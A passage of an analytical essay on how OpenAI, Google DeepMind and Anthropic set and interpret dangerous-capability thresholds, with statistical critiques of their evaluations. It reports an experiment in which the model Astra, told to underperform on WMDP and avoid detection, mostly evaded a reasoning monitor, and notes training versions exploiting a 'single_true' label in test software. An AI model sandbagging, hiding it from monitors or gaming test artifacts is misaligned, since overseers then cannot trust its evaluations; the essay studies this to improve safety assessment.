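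OpenAI had also not yet specified the safeguards it would require for a model with Critical hacking ability. In the 2025 framework, it said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December.

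OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and concluded that they were sufficient for release. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. These may have been good decisions, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to judge them against. Setting a cut-off in advance commits a developer to little if it can decide afterwards how to respond.

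### What "cannot rule out" means as a probability

"Cannot rule out" literally applies to any probability above zero, so it is more useful to read it as meaning that OpenAI acts at a low probability because it thinks a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Acting at 1%, for example, implies that it considers a miss at least 99 times as bad.

Low action probabilities are plausible for what OpenAI calls severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose safeguards on a capable model would prevent a one-in-1,000 chance of a $210 billion loss, which is $210 million in expected harm. If the safeguards cost $10 million, the action probability is 4.8%, as in the earlier example.

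But a developer might act at a low probability for other reasons. Safeguards cost less to reuse than to build, and OpenAI expects to reuse many of them. If extending existing safeguards to the next model costs $1 million, the action probability falls from 4.8% to 0.5%, even though the company's view of the danger hasn't changed.

OpenAI could lift its August restrictions if further tests were reassuring, but it couldn't undo a theft of the model. While more evidence is on the way, that may also justify restricting a model for a few weeks, even if the probability that it has a dangerous capability is too low to justify permanent restrictions.

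The phrase may also describe the tests rather than the stakes. If every new model passes a developer's tests, the developer can't use them to rule out dangerous capabilities, however it weighs the two errors. Another developer with harder tests might clear an equally capable model.

Safeguards burden users as well as developers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It didn't estimate the size of this burden, so its warning can't be converted into a loss ratio.

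A competitor's model can also change the calculation. Under the framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. In the $210 million example, if half the harm would happen anyway because attackers would switch to the other model, the action probability would double to 9.5%.

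A probability would tell readers more than the label does, because "Treated as High" could mean a 10% chance that the model is capable or a 90% chance. Probabilities would also let outsiders check, over several models, whether the company's estimates were too high or too low. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* similarly criticizes the 2025 framework for dropping the earlier Low and Medium levels, which it describes as useful for tracking how dangerous a model was before it reached High.

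### Google's early-warning level

At Google DeepMind, a score above the alert threshold leads to an expert review, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't determine whether the model has reached the critical level.

The right distance between the two levels depends on how fast models improve. Suppose ability rises by an average of 5 points between assessments, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a model just below the alert threshold to have at most a 5% chance of passing the critical level before the next assessment, the alert threshold must be

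$$5+1.645\times5\approx13.2$$

points below the critical level. If the test also has a 3-point error, the gap has to be 14.6 points. If progress then doubles to 10 points between assessments, the gap has to be 19.6 points, and a developer that left it at 14.6 would get its warnings too late.

OpenAI's High level serves partly as an early warning of its Critical level. For hacking, High came in February 2026, about seven months before Critical in September.

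Google can move the alert threshold after such a review, which is reasonable if the review shows that the test tasks were much easier than the real activity. But Google would be changing the threshold after seeing a score, and it has a commercial interest in fewer alerts. It could reduce this problem by saying beforehand what findings would justify a change and publishing how earlier models would have fared under the new threshold.

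### Anthropic's comparisons between models

Anthropic has had to rely less on preset cut-offs as its models have outgrown the tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task in which the model made a program run 427 times faster. The cut-off was a 100-fold speedup, and a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still released the model under ASL-3, its existing level of safeguards, instead of the stricter ASL-4.

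According to the essay, Anthropic based its decision about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample of staff, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether employees can judge a model's autonomy accurately. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was in a "gray zone" where the company could no longer simply rule out the higher level.

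thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". He didn't expect it to give reliable answers for Opus 5. His two views are compatible, because a weak process can still reach the right answer, especially when a model is well short of the danger.

Anthropic has since compared new models with ones it has already assessed. In May, it concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

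Comparing two models on the same test is more precise than scoring one alone, but any mistake in the verdict on the earlier model carries over to the new one. If there is a 5% chance that Anthropic wrongly cleared the earlier model for some danger, there is at least a 5% chance that an equally capable new model would be wrongly cleared too, however precise the comparison. A comparison of overall ability may also hide a gain in one dangerous area.

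Small gains can also add up. Suppose a comparison can't detect improvements below 2 points. If a developer compares each of five successive models only with the one before, ability could rise by nearly 10 points without any comparison showing it. Comparing all five with the same earlier model would avoid this.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. OpenAI had drawn similar conclusions about Astra's biology skills that month. The conclusion about the higher level needs stronger evidence because an error there would mean missing a dangerous capability, whereas an error about the lower level would be a false alarm.

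In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also changed an assessment because of how its models behaved during testing, citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Lower confidence makes sense after such incidents, but without a probability before and after, readers can't tell how much confidence Anthropic lost.

### Whether published results support the conclusions

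None of the three companies appears to publish the sensitivity or specificity of its dangerous-capability tests, a base rate, a loss ratio, or scores broken down by prompt format. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which are other names for predictive value and sensitivity, but it reports neither in its account of Astra's capability tests.

OpenAI reports error rates for the monitors that watch Astra's behaviour, and these error rates make some of the capability results less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't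 reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide that it was underperforming on purpose.

Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it hid any ability in the biology tests. But the low scores on Critical biology are less reassuring if nobody could have detected sandbagging. The framework's solution is either to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound only if the model declines openly, because it doesn't correct for answers that the model gets wrong on purpose.

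Sampling error can also leave a reassuring conclusion in doubt. Astra solved 78.05% of 41 research bugs, equivalent to 32 bugs. OpenAI reported this result as below its cut-off for High in AI self-improvement. If the bugs are a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. A cut-off of 85%, for example, would be inside that interval, so the result wouldn't show that Astra's true success rate was below it.

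These gaps support the complaint in the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies publish too little for outsiders to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the next step, noting that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Developers have good reasons for using expert judgement. A mechanical rule would have counted Astra's first browser attack as a success against the public release and accepted the ExploitBench score without correction. Experts corrected both results. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group should consider factors such as the quality of a test's method alongside the scores.

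But experts can also explain away an unwelcome flag. Outsiders could check for this by recording whether expert judgement made each decision more or less cautious. In the examples here, OpenAI used judgement to add safeguards before it was certain they were necessary, while Google and Anthropic used it to set aside a score above a cut-off. A few cases can't show bias, but outsiders would have reason to worry if a company's experts dismissed most flags over many models and never overruled a result that raised no flag.

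Whether the secrecy is justified is harder to judge. OpenAI withheld the names of the software Astra broke into because the flaws might still be open to attack. It also kept its biological attack scenarios private, but showed them to selected outsiders. Security is a sound reason to hide exploits and test questions, but it doesn't explain why the companies publish no error rates or loss ratios, which would be of little use to an attacker. More likely, the companies haven't measured the error rates because they have so few reference models.

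Outsiders with access to a company's systems could check more than the public can. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could also help with capability decisions if OpenAI showed them the cut-offs before testing and the reasons for each verdict.

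### Fixing cut-offs when tests wear out

Fixing a cut-off before the test stops a developer from choosing one to suit the score. But a fixed cut-off becomes less useful as models saturate the test, meaning that they score close to the maximum. For this reason, OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to assess High hacking ability and is considering retiring two of its four High biology tests.

A saturated test flags nearly every model. Suppose 20% of models are capable and all of them reach the cut-off, but so do 90% of the others. A flag then raises the probability that a model is capable from 20% to only 21.7%. Keeping the old cut-off would preserve the developer's commitment but leave the flags almost uninformative. The developer could raise the cut-off if models' scores still differ enough to separate them, or it could switch to a harder test.

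Sometimes the test itself is faulty. One of the biology tests that OpenAI retired asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target. The cut-off was 30%, and Astra scored zero while Sol scored 7.6%. Exactly one protein in each set was correct, but OpenAI didn't tell the models this. Some earlier versions of the model in training worked it out from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

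A model with this information that named one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, more often than either Astra or Sol. The score therefore depended partly on whether the model had information about how many answers to give. Choosing the 30% cut-off in advance did not prevent this problem, which OpenAI found only by reading transcripts.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It has no maximum score, so it may remain useful for longer than a quiz. But it measures general ability, so it is a better guide to the base rate than to whether a model can carry out a particular attack. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the results will take judgement.

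When a developer has to replace a test, it can still commit to a method for choosing the new cut-off, such as the 80th percentile of scores from a stated number of experts. It could give the cut-off to an outside assessor before running the new model, which would prove that the cut-off came first without revealing the questions. It could also run both the old and new tests for one generation of models, as OpenAI did with Critical biology. If the results conflict, the developer should explain why before acting on the more convenient one.
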